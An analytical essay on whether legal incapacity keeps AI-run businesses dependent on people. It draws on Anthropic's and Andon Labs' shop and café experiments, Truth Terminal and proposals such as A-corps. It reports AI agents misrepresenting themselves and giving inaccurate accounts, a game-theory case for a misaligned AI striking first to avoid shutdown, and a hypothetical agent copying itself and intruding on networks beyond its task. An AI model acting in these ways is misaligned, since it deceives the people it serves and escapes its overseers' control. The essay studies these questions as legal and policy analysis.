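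A key is also easier to lose than a bank account, as the bZx theft showed. If somebody copied Pinebox's key and used it to make payments, no bank could reverse them, and Pinebox would need a lawyer to pursue the thief.

In May 2025 Coinbase, an American exchange, launched x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for online services in stablecoins as they request them. By December 2025 the company was reporting more than 100 million payments. But that count is a poor measure of how much AI agents were buying, because the protocol is meant for payments as small as a fraction of a cent, and some of the surge that autumn came from people buying a speculative token through it.

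Established financial companies have mostly kept a person or business as the customer and given the software limited access. Visa and Mastercard both announced programmes in 2025 that let an agent pay with a credential tied to a cardholder's account. Ant International, a payments company, introduced a business account that agents can use under set permissions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). Despite the headline, the account appears to belong to a merchant, whose software can move the money.

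### A model the company rents

Pinebox can buy servers but not the leading AI models, because their developers sell access and keep the models on computers they control. A developer can therefore withdraw the software that runs the company, even though the company owns everything else it uses.

Developers routinely retire old models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public one. In June 2025, it gave one customer, the coding company Windsurf, less than a week's notice before ending most of its direct access to several Claude models, amid reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf.

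An AI developer may also refuse customers because of who owns them. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from countries where it does not offer its models, such as China. A supplier with such a rule has a reason to ask about ownership, even when no government does. Pinebox might have trouble answering if it had no members, or if its only member were a second company that Pinebox owned.

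An ordinary business can switch to another model, and so can Pinebox if its operating agreement allows it. But suppose the agreement gives legal effect only to the output of one named model, and nobody can amend the agreement. When the developer retires that model, Pinebox will still exist and own its money, but it will have no way to make decisions. To avoid this, Nora would need to write a clause on how the company chooses a successor model, including whether the old model or an outsider makes the choice.

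She could avoid the problem with an open-weight model, which others can copy and run because its developer publishes the numbers that determine its behaviour. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 this way in January 2025, under a licence that allows commercial use. R1 has 671 billion of these numbers and needs a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, though much smaller models run on a good desktop computer. Pinebox could own both the server and its copy of the model, and DeepSeek could not take the copy back.

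Pinebox would still need electricity, an internet connection and somebody to replace failed parts. Data centres sell all three, and Pinebox could switch to another if one refused its business. It would also eventually have to replace its model or compete against companies with better ones. An open-weight model therefore leaves Pinebox dependent on suppliers it can replace, whereas a hosted model can leave it dependent on one developer.

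### Anthropic's office shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses, put a Claude agent called Claudius in charge of a small self-service shop at Anthropic's San Francisco office. In this experiment, called Project Vend, Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

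The first phase lost money. Claudius told people it was human and wearing a blue blazer, and Anthropic's employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). For a time, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

Anthropic and Andon Labs then gave Claudius a newer model and better tools for tracking customers and stock, and expanded the business to New York and London. The loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but Claudius was still naive about contracts and impostors. It was ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until somebody pointed out that a 1958 federal law bans onion futures. It also offered to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. Legal mistakes like these are dangerous in a company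 with nobody to catch them.

The vending business has kept improving. In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said he did not think humans could do much better at it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). But Andon Labs' test with about 25 Fortune journalists had mixed results. An agent called Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery, which suggests progress against impostors. It then lost track of orders that arrived at the same time, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the event.

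### Andon Market

For its next experiment, Andon Labs rented a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. The shop opened in April 2026 as Andon Market. The company gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a $100,000 budget, a corporate card and an instruction to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the books and candles, set the prices and interviewed the staff.

Luna legally owns none of the shop, although the shop's website, Andon Market, describes it as the city's first "AI-owned boutique". The founders, Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed the lease, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. The rent is about $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the three-year term, far more than Luna's whole budget. The lease therefore depends on a tenant with other money, because a landlord who relied on that budget alone would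 be taking a considerable risk.

Andon Labs also employs the workers, with guaranteed pay. Luna told Sherwood News that it runs on Andon Labs' own infrastructure and uses Stripe for payments, Square for checkout and Gusto for staff administration. Any profit would presumably go to Andon Labs, since Luna cannot own it. The Next Web reported that the shop had not made a profit by August, and Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported that it was still losing money in September.

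How much Luna decides alone is less clear. Its post about the shop, *On Running a Real Business*, lists a bank account among the tools it can use and describes Luna ordering tinned seafood and changing work schedules without approval. Luna refers broken tools and strategic questions to "the Board", meaning the people at Andon Labs. Luna's account deserves some caution. According to Moneywise, Luna explained in a telephone interview with NBC why it had chosen a particular brand of tea, then emailed minutes later to admit that the shop did not sell tea.

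Some of Luna's mistakes were only wasteful, such as ordering 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then putting 999 of them on sale. Others stopped the shop from making sales. Two doctors who visited in June could not buy anything because Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take money. They spent about two weeks arranging to buy two mugs by email, and the mugs arrived broken. The employee could easily have sold them the mugs, so permission to take payment would have helped more here than a better model.

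The dismissal of an employee in August shows how much prompting Luna needed. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training, but it had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote months earlier. Andon Labs eventually told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out. Barmann (2026) adds in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Luna quickly suggested a replacement who had missed the first interview.

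Andon Labs reserved the power to block illegal or unethical decisions, so the experiment is weak evidence about how Luna would do alone. Still, people had to start the process here and check its result, and a memberless company might have nobody to do either.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Andon Labs signed this lease too, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and secured a permit for outdoor seating. The café also passed a Swedish labour inspection. Agents can evidently do a lot of official paperwork when an existing company backs the application.

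Mona did worse at running the café. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that it also bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the baristas explained that the eggs would probably explode. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, including some setup costs.

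The café's later losses are more worrying because setup costs no longer explain them. Tuutti (2026) reported in November, in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. The café also has to pay rent and the baristas' wages. A company in this position needs an investor more urgently than a signatory, and an investor will usually want some control in return.

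### Truth Terminal's fortune

Truth Terminal is a chatbot known for holding a large amount of cryptocurrency. Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand researcher and artist, built it from an open-weight model and began posting its output on X in 2024. That July, the American investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin after an exchange of posts. In October, an anonymous person created a token called GOAT, based on a joke religion the chatbot often wrote about, and people sent some of it to the chatbot's wallet. Truth Terminal promoted the token. GOAT's total market value passed $1 billion in November, and the chatbot's own holdings were soon worth millions on paper.

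The chatbot did this without a shop, employees or a licence, and made money by attracting attention instead of selling a service. But Ayrey ran the X account, screened the posts and controlled the wallet. The chatbot could influence the price of its tokens but could not spend them without him. Since a program cannot own property, Andreessen's gift presumably legally belonged to Ayrey or an entity he set up, whatever Andreessen intended.

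Ayrey has described plans for a nonprofit, the Truth Collective, to hold the assets until the law lets an AI own them. That would separate the chatbot's money from his own, which matters if he dies, divorces or goes bankrupt. Whether Ayrey would still control the chatbot depends on who runs the nonprofit and who keeps the key.

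## Does legal incapacity keep AI dependent on people?

Because AI systems lack legal capacity, they can do business only through a person or company. This doesn't ensure that the company has a human owner, or that a human owner pays attention. Owners can lose control of an AI-run company without any of Bayern's legal techniques, by letting the software run it unsupervised.

### The argument step by step

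The argument that incapacity keeps AI dependent on people has five steps:

1. An AI system cannot own property or make contracts.
2. Doing business requires both.
3. An AI system that does business must therefore act for a human principal.
4. The principal will keep control of the business and take the profit.
5. The economy will therefore go on serving people.

AI lacks legal capacity today, though a legislature could change that. Any company with premises, staff or loans needs property and contracts, because landlords and lenders want somebody they can sue. Very small online purchases depend less on them. A program that pays a cent for a weather forecast and gets it at once hardly needs an enforceable contract, and it can pay from a cryptocurrency wallet. Software could probably trade this way on a small scale, but a large business would need somebody able to sue.

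An AI system that cannot own property or make contracts needs a legal person that can, but that legal person can be a company rather than a human. Most companies ultimately have human owners, perhaps through several other companies. Bayern's memberless LLC has none, and neither does his pair of LLCs that own each other. Whether an AI needs a human principal therefore depends on company law. If one state allowed such companies, that could be enough to remove the need, because other states normally recognise companies formed there.

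The prediction that the principal will keep control and take the profit combines two things, and people often have one without the other. People who save through a pension fund profit from hundreds of companies without controlling any of them. A human owner of an AI-run company could easily end up in the same position.

Even with attentive human owners, the economy would serve those owners and not necessarily people in general. Everybody else would need some other source of income.

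### One business, five arrangements

Suppose an AI system runs Pinebox, Nora's storage business, which earns $10,000 a month in profit. The system can make payments from the company's account because it has to pay suppliers. Nora could arrange the ownership in several ways.

In the active-owner version, Nora is the sole member and checks the accounts every week. In the passive-owner version, she is still the sole member, but she has set up a monthly transfer to herself and has not looked at the business for years. In the nominee version, a man named Owen has replaced her as sole member, and Pinebox pays him $500 a month to follow whatever instructions the program gives. In the memberless version, Nora has left and nobody has replaced her, and the operating agreement overrides the 90-day rule and forbids payouts. Under Delaware's draft, Pinebox is an AIC, and its member is Fernhill, a company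 Nora owns.

| Arrangement | Who can replace the AI? | Who can empty the account? | Who receives the profit? | What ends the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active sole owner | Nora | Nora, after providing for debts. The program could do it in practice | Nora | Nora's decision, 90 days without a member, or an order from a court or state officials |
| Passive owner | Nora | Nora, after providing for debts. The program could do it in practice | Nora | The same events as for an active owner |
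| Nominee | Owen, if he breaks his promise | Owen, if he breaks his promise. The program could do it in practice | Owen gets $500 and the company keeps $9,500 | Owen's decision, 90 days without a member, or an order from a court or state officials |
| Memberless LLC | Nobody, unless the operating agreement names someone | The program, in practice | The company | An event named in the operating agreement, or action by the state |
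| Delaware AIC, as drafted | Fernhill | Fernhill or the AI can order payouts, but must leave the required capital. The AI could ignore that limit in practice | Fernhill | Fernhill's decision, an event named in the operating agreement, the loss of its member, or an order from a court or the trial's administrator |

The active and passive owners have identical rights under LLC law, whether or not they read the accounts. Anyone who expects human owners to stay in control is therefore predicting how they will behave, and the owners' legal position gives little support to that prediction. Passive ownership also needs no new statute or favorable court ruling, so Nora could start now.

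She could still dismiss the program the same day if she learned that profits had fallen to $4,000 a month. That power is worth more if several other AI systems could take over the work than if she would have to run the business herself. But it is useful only if she finds out that something is wrong, and the program may be writing the reports she would rely on.

The nominee has the same power and a stronger temptation to use it. After a year, Pinebox has saved $114,000 and Owen has earned $6,000. After three years, it has saved $342,000. As sole member, Owen could rewrite the operating agreement and take the savings. His promise to obey the program would be hard to enforce, because Pinebox would have to sue him and he controls Pinebox. The arrangement becomes less stable as the business succeeds. A human still has the final say, but this is an odd safeguard because it works only if Owen breaks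 the promise he was paid to keep.

Only the memberless LLC has, by default, no person who can step in or collect the profit. Passive ownership keeps a human owner but removes her control. If every court rejected Bayern's reading of the LLC statutes, the memberless company would disappear, but passive ownership would be unaffected.

Under the Delaware form, the profit still goes to an owner. The Delaware General Assembly's text lets either the AI agent or the member decide to make a payout, so the AI could not withhold money from Fernhill by refusing to declare one. The required capital must stay in the company, and a member that knowingly took too much would have to return the excess.

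The draft also makes the member owe the company duties of loyalty and care, but these would do little to prevent passive ownership because only the member may sue on the company's behalf. If Fernhill neglected Pinebox, it would have to sue itself. A receiver appointed to close the company might be able to bring the claim, but only after the neglect had done its damage. Fernhill's duty to keep Pinebox funded gives it a better reason to pay attention, but apart from that duty, the AIC would let an owner be almost entirely passive.

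### AI as a service

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a reason unrelated to legal status to expect AI to keep working for people. Drexler describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services. People want AI to drive a car, design a spacecraft or care for a patient. Someone who wants a document translated needs a system that translates it well, and would gain nothing if the system also had plans of its own.

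In Drexler's model, many services working together could do anything a single all-purpose agent could do, including developing new services. Some of these services would be agents, but with stable and limited tasks. Drexler concludes that military and economic competition give people surprisingly little reason to build agents that direct themselves. Four years later, he applied the same framework to large language models.

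He also argues that competition gives people little reason to hand over their most important decisions. His argument depends on distinguishing tactics from strategy. In tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, a fraction of a second can matter, so people who insist on deciding for themselves will lose. Strategy allows more time, and quality matters more than speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can also propose excellent options for a person to choose among. Even a strategy that calls for instant action can be worked out slowly. American nuclear strategy provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice, but planners have revised it over decades.

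For Pinebox, this would mean the program sets prices from minute to minute and Nora decides once a year whether to expand, sell or take the profits. Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep this kind of authority unless somebody forces them out. He argues that handing it over would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits unless they could be very confident that the AI would choose as they wished.

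Drexler does not think this outcome is guaranteed. The same services would make self-directed agents easier to build, and he thinks somebody probably will build them unless others actively prevent it. Some recent systems also have broader jobs than his examples. Luna was instructed to run a San Francisco shop at a profit, which leaves far more decisions to the software than a translation request does, though Andon Labs can still switch Luna off.

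None of this reasoning relies on legal incapacity. Drexler observes that law, regulation and ethics require human oversight of medical experiments and treatment, so an AI system that helps with medical research has to work within that oversight. He also thinks some future AI systems may deserve to be treated as persons and could coexist with humans under laws that restrict both as little as possible. That is closer to an argument for giving AI legal capacity than for denying it.

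Legislators who want to bar AI from owning property and managing companies make the legal version of this argument. Combined with Drexler's view, it makes the case that legal incapacity sets a default. A new AI system starts out as somebody's tool or service and remains one unless a person forms a company, writes the program into its operating agreement and then leaves the company.

Defaults matter because most people never change them, but if Bayern is right about the statutes, changing this one takes only a filing fee and some careful drafting. The default also doesn't stop an owner from keeping her company but no longer supervising it.

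### Can owners lose control and remain owners?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect competition to push people out of decisions much further than Drexler does. They argue that the economy serves people partly because people steer it deliberately, for example through boycotts and strikes, and partly, though less obviously, because it depends on them. Businesses need workers, who spend their wages on what businesses produce. The paper puts consumer spending at about 70 percent of the American economy, and labour's share at around 60 percent for more than a century.

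If AI replaced most workers, strikes would lose their force and households would lose their main income, even if no AI system owned anything.

Competition would also push owners to give up control. If Nora took two days to approve each price change while a rival's program changed prices hourly, she would lose customers and stop approving prices. A year later she would stop approving suppliers for the same reason, and then investments. Each choice would be sensible, and she would receive her $10,000 a month throughout. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give it up, possibly until they cannot compete at all. They also doubt that people could supervise AI work properly, because there would be too much of it and it would move too fast.

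They describe two degrees of what they call disempowerment. In the milder case, people stay wealthy through shares or government payments, but AI systems make more and more of the economy's decisions and direct its resources towards purposes that have little to do with human needs. In the extreme case, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and some necessities become unaffordable.

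Legal incapacity matters more to the extreme case, in which AI-run companies outbid people for land, than Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. If such a company has human owners, the money it spends is ultimately theirs. A few rich owners could price everyone else out, but that would be a conflict between people. People as a whole would lose out only if the money belonged to companies without human owners, or if the owners could no longer direct or collect it in practice. Kulveit and colleagues mention in passing that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves", but most of their argument concerns companies that people still own.

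They also cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. The comparison is a good warning that owning assets now does not secure a share of future wealth. It is weaker evidence that people would lose out to machines, because the entrepreneurs were also people.

Governments could tax AI-run companies, including memberless ones, and share out the money, so people would benefit even from businesses that no person owned. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make everyone depend on the state just when the state had less need of its citizens. They compare it to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can be less responsive to citizens because they don't rely on taxing them.

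Drexler drew his distinction between tactics and strategy six years earlier, but it is still one of the better replies. Making one decision a year would barely slow Nora down. The disagreement is about whether such a decision would amount to control. If the program prepares the options and the figures behind them, she may approve whatever it lists first. Drexler thinks people can build advisory systems that don't push a particular option, and can have independent systems check one another's proposals. But he concedes that competition may favour systems whose advice is appealing for the wrong reasons.

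Competition should also put less pressure on Nora to give up her right to dismiss the program than to stop supervising it. Pinebox loses customers when she checks every price, while keeping the right to intervene puts it at almost no disadvantage until she uses it. The pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe therefore explains why owners might stop supervising, but not why they would stop being owners. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, passive ownership will become very common, and memberless companies could remain rare.

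Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that scenarios of this kind leave out resistance and include only feedback loops that make matters worse. People organise and fight back when a technology threatens them, and they react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. His example is a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of an economy run by AI could likewise provoke a political reaction long before such an economy exists.

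Some evidence already supports this. Ohio and Missouri legislators proposed barring AI from managing companies while most AI-run businesses were still experiments, and a congressional committee began investigating Delaware's AI companies before anyone could form one.

Jedlička is a little unfair to say that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They also propose countermeasures, including limits on AI owning assets, though they expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps because companies will try harder to get around rules that cost them more profit. But they do not work out how strong the opposition might be, and their conclusion depends heavily on it being weak. Jedlička's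 own view is not especially comforting either, since he thinks the conflict over AI could itself be among the most serious disruptions.

### Who would give away a profitable business?

A passive owner needs no unusual motive, because she keeps the profit. A founder who leaves Pinebox with no members and no payouts gives up $120,000 a year. If a buyer would pay four years' profit for the business, she also gives up a sale worth $480,000.

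When she leaves, she could give up less by keeping her right to payouts and having Pinebox's agreement require it to distribute its spare cash every month. Pinebox would then have no member but would still earn money for a human. Or she could sell the software to Pinebox before she leaves, for $10,000 a month over four years. Until it finished paying, she would be a creditor and could sue it. An AI-run company becomes fully independent of its founder only when she gives up the financial benefit as well as control.

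Some founders might never have wanted the profit, like those of the grant-giving organisation that Bayern imagines. Such a company has no owner, but its founders set it up to serve people. It would weaken the argument from incapacity without obviously harming people.

Others might act for the sake of the AI. Andreessen's gift to Truth Terminal and Ayrey's plans for its assets are some evidence of this, although neither man gave up a working business. If more people agreed with Drexler that some AI systems may deserve to be treated as persons, larger gifts would be more plausible.

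A founder might also want to put a business beyond the reach of regulators, as the founders of bZx hoped to do when they handed it to a DAO. Leaving the company would do little to protect her from its debts, because limited liability already protects a passive owner. It would help more if she expected an order to shut the program down, because she could truthfully say she no longer had the power to do so. A court might still hold her responsible for arranging this. LoPucki's worry about criminal uses applies most directly to founders with this motive.

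The program could not easily buy Nora out with Pinebox's own savings, because she is the sole member and can already take that money without leaving. It would need money from elsewhere to make her a real offer.

Another memberless company could provide it. Suppose one founder gives away a business like Pinebox, and the company saves its profit of $10,000 a month. After four years it has $480,000, enough to buy a similar business from an owner who wants to retire. With two businesses, it can afford a third after two more years. If it paid no tax and every business stayed equally profitable, it would own five after eight years and four months. The sellers would not need to be generous or care about AI. A shortage of willing founders would therefore limit how many of these companies start, but not how large they could grow.

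Those assumptions about profit are optimistic, since Andon Labs' shop and café were both still losing money this autumn. A memberless company could borrow, but it would have no owner to put in another $20,000 after a bad year or to guarantee its lease. A human owner could therefore be a competitive advantage in an uncertain business, even if she doesn't oversee it.

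## Should the law require a human behind every company?

Requiring a human behind every company would give the authorities somebody to question, fine or imprison, but would not ensure that the company could pay for the harm it did. Some scholars think the law can hold an AI-run company to account directly, without a human. Others would keep a human owner but let AI run the company. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) want every company to have at least one human with real control over it. Erik Hoel works at Bicameral Labs, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

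### A company to sue

John Nay and the law professor Daniel Gervais argued in *Science* in 2023 that governments should put AI inside a legal form instead of trying to ban powerful systems. An injured person would then have a defined entity to sue. If a program deletes a clinic's files and nobody admits to running it, the clinic has to find whoever launched the program before it can claim anything. But if the program acts through Pinebox, Nora's automated storage company, the clinic can sue Pinebox and collect from its bank account.

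The European Parliament had a similar aim in 2017 when it suggested a legal status for "electronic persons". According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), the purpose was to ensure that a legal person would owe compensation when nobody could trace the harm to a particular human's fault.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) objects that creating a new legal person is "an empty formality" if that person owns nothing. If a self-driving car were its own legal person, the manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim from the car. One reply is to require the company to hold money, as Delaware's draft does, but that works only if the money stays where claimants can reach it.

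The power to dissolve companies is a weaker safeguard against AI-run companies than *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) suggests. The paper argues that these companies are little cause for concern because a government can dissolve any company it created. But American officials need legal grounds to dissolve a company, and they can dissolve only those formed in their own state. Dissolution also doesn't stop the software, which can go on working for another company.

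Bayern's case for autonomous organisations depends more on what founders could promise than on lawsuits. Donors to his fund for mathematical proofs would not need to trust the founders, because nobody could overrule the software that chooses the winners. But if the fund paid $1,000 for every new proof that a computer can check, somebody might find a way to produce thousands of trivial ones. The software would then keep paying until the money ran out, whereas a human board would quickly change the rule.

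The founders could avoid this by letting an outsider suspend payments but not choose winners. The fund would keep most of its independence and would again have a human behind it. Bayern's most attractive examples therefore don't require removing people entirely.

*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* argues that AI would create more economic value as a manager with its own legal personality than as a tool. Companies can already get some of that value, since an operating agreement can let Pinebox's program set every price. Legal personality would add more in places that require a human director, because the company would no longer have to pay someone to sign the program's decisions.

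### Giving AI something to lose

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, want to give AI legal powers for a different reason, which is to protect people. In "AI Rights for Human Safety", they propose economic rights like those of companies, according to *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025).

They worry about a capable AI system whose goals differ from ours. People might shut it down or retrain it, so it may do better by acting against them first. People can reason the same way about the AI. A simple game with invented numbers shows the problem. The people's score comes first in each pair.

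| | The AI leaves people alone | The AI tries to seize control |
|---|---|---|
| **People leave the AI alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **People shut the AI down** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If people leave the AI alone, it scores 5 by seizing control and 3 by keeping the peace. If people try to shut it down, it scores 1 by fighting and 0 by doing nothing. The AI therefore does better by striking whatever people do, and people do better by striking whatever the AI does. Both sides strike and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each by keeping the peace. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

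Offering to pay the AI for its work would not help much if it could not own the payment, because people could take the money back. The offer is more believable if the AI has the right to own property and enforce contracts. Suppose future trade is then worth 4 to each side, which makes peace worth 7. Striking is still worth 5 at most, because it ends the trade. Each side now does better by keeping the peace if it expects the other to do the same.

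An AI that expects people to shut it down still does better by striking first, because it gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0. With these payoffs, it should keep the peace if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that people will do the same. Rights can make peace worthwhile, but each side also needs some reason to trust the other.

The argument depends on trade being worth more to the AI than conquest. A much more capable AI might get 10 from seizing control, rather than the 7 it gets from peace, because it could take everything people own and do their work itself.

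Salib and Goldstein's later work with Yonathan Arbel, another law professor, suggests a reply. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that many AI-run companies would profit from an orderly economy and so have a reason to help defend it. If these companies defeated half of all attempts to seize control, and a failed attempt scored 0, an attempt would score 5 on average and peace would again score higher. But the companies might join the attacker if they expected a share of the gains.

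Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, objects that giving AI rights necessarily means losing human control, because the purpose of rights is freedom from control. This is largely correct, and Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on it, because rights that people could cancel whenever they liked would give an AI little reason to keep the peace.

Hoel also expects AI systems to use any rights they get to argue for more. Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* points out that the law can grant economic rights without the vote or free speech. Hoel answers that American companies already have some political rights, so an AI that runs a company can use them too. It could, for instance, spend the company's money on election campaigns. When the Supreme Court protected such spending in 2010, it described companies as associations of citizens, so a court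 might treat a company with no citizens in it differently.

### Human owners and AI managers

Arbel and colleagues would keep human owners for companies run by AI. They begin by imagining a homeowner who lets an AI assistant speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults an AI service from another developer, and sends cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the agent that approved the connection.

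Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that AI runs and publicly identified humans own. A change of owner would take effect only once the public record showed it. The first AI manager would receive a master key, a secret code for signing the company's actions. The manager could then issue limited permissions to other agents. One might be allowed to read network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100.

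Anyone dealing with the company would check these permissions automatically against a public registry. Any action with a valid signature would count as the company's own, whichever agent took it. The FBI could then trace the agent's permission to the company and its owner.

Finding the owner would often not be enough, because the homeowner could hardly have prevented the intrusion. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. Walmart is sometimes at fault, but the law would work badly if it could not also punish the killer. They want penalties that also change what the AI does.

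For that to work, a penalty has to reach the AI systems that made the decision. Nobody knows how to count these systems, since one agent can become 17 in a second. Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corp to sort them without anyone having to count. Whatever its goal, an AI needs money and computing power, and the company owns both. They therefore expect the AI with the master key to share it only with systems that will use the money as it would.

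They imagine two copies of the same model. One holds the key and is told to book a flight to Istanbul, and the other is told to book one to Copenhagen. If the first copy gives the second full access, the second may spend the money on a ticket to Copenhagen. The first copy might instead let the second look up taxis to the airport, and extend its permissions if that goes well. A system with the same goal as the first copy could safely have more access.

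Some keyholders will misjudge this, and the systems inside their companies will race to spend the money on different things until the company goes broke. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to be those whose controlling systems share a goal. Fining such a company would work much as fining an ordinary firm does, because it would take money from the systems best able to prevent the next offence.

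They assume only that AI acts as if it is pursuing a goal, not that it feels fear or wants anything. Their prediction comes from economic theory, and they report no experiment that tests it. The sorting could also cost other people money, because companies that fail may leave suppliers and injured customers unpaid. The shared goal could also be a bad one, since a group of AI systems that all pursue fraud could form a very stable company.

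The owner's right to the profits can also keep fines from affecting the AI. If Nora takes Pinebox's $10,000 profit every month, a $3,000 fine reduces her income but not the program's budget. Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner might take all the money and close the company. They suggest that owners of successful companies may choose to pay their AI a kind of salary by letting it spend some company money on its own goals. Nora might give the program $500 a month and deduct fines from it. But she would do this only if the program worked better with an allowance, and competitors who paid nothing would have lower costs.

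Arbel and colleagues also doubt that enough people would use A-corps voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer would prefer not to know who is on the other side. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require AI agents to act through registered A-corps, and require businesses to check that the agents they deal with do so. A business that didn't check could share liability for the harm an agent caused.

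LoPucki wanted to prevent algorithms from controlling companies because he expected criminals to benefit most. Arbel and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that a registered company is the best way to make an AI's actions traceable. Both could be right, since LoPucki was writing about companies without human controllers and every A-corp has a human owner on record.

A last objection is that successful A-corps would gradually take over the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation will go to somebody anyway, and that governments could tax them. Voters could also bar A-corps from critical industries or let them grow only after a good safety record. This reply assumes that voters will keep their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

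### A holding company above the AI

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes that an AI act through an operating company that is limited to a stated purpose and owned by a holding company under human control. If Pinebox were the operating company, Nora would have to control its parent, Fernhill, herself, whereas Delaware's draft would let her hand Fernhill over to the program.

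Brensing thinks today's approach, which always holds a developer, operator or owner responsible, will become a formality as AI systems make more decisions without human involvement. A company would give such a system limited powers that people could later withdraw, and no one would have to decide whether the system is conscious. Brensing is developing a pilot that uses limited companies in the European Union.

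Supervision can become a formality at the higher level too. Fernhill's human directors could approve whatever Pinebox's program proposed, just as a passive owner does. To address this, Brensing would make the holding company ultimately liable, although company law usually doesn't hold a parent liable for its subsidiary. If Fernhill had assets to lose, its directors would then have a reason to supervise closely.

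Brensing mentions a similar design by Okuno and Okuno (2025), in which a master LLC maintains the AI model and each use of the model has a separate legal compartment with its own assets and debts. The separation would protect Pinebox's storage business if a translation service using the same model failed. It would also limit what the translation service's customers could collect.

### Why many small companies are worse than one

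AI entities cost almost nothing to create, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), so an owner can divide one business among many companies with little money in each. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that this can defeat capital requirements.

Suppose the law requires every AI-run company to hold $50,000. Nora could put $1 million into Pinebox, or $50,000 into each of 20 companies. If a hospital loses $1 million worth of records stored with Pinebox, Pinebox can pay in full, but one of the 20 smaller companies could pay only $50,000. Splitting the money complies with the rule and cuts the most Nora can lose from one accident by 95 percent.

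Arbel and colleagues think the cost of registering and funding each company would discourage splitting a business into many companies, and they note that AT&T has not divided itself into millions of subsidiaries. But AT&T would need people to do the extra paperwork, while an AI could do much of it for Nora. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes LoPucki's finding that forming a company could take as little as an hour and cost as little as $70. Delaware's draft fee of $1,000 a year would be a stronger deterrent, though $19,000 a year for 19 more companies might still be cheap protection against a $1 million claim.

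Zucca also argues that many of these companies would run on the same AI model. If a fault made each of Nora's 20 companies lose $1 million worth of records in the same week, they would owe $20 million in total and have $1 million between them. Insurance works best when accidents happen independently, so that many customers' payments cover a few losses. It works less well when one fault can cause losses for every customer at once.

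The developer of the model is usually best placed to prevent such a fault, but Zucca argues that it bears only a small fraction of the harm under present rules. He compares this to securitisation, in which a lender sells the risk on its loans but must keep at least 5 percent of it. Five percent of the $19 million that Nora's companies cannot pay is $950,000. By Zucca's reasoning, the developer should bear nearly all of the $19 million, or the full $20 million if nobody can observe how carefully it worked.

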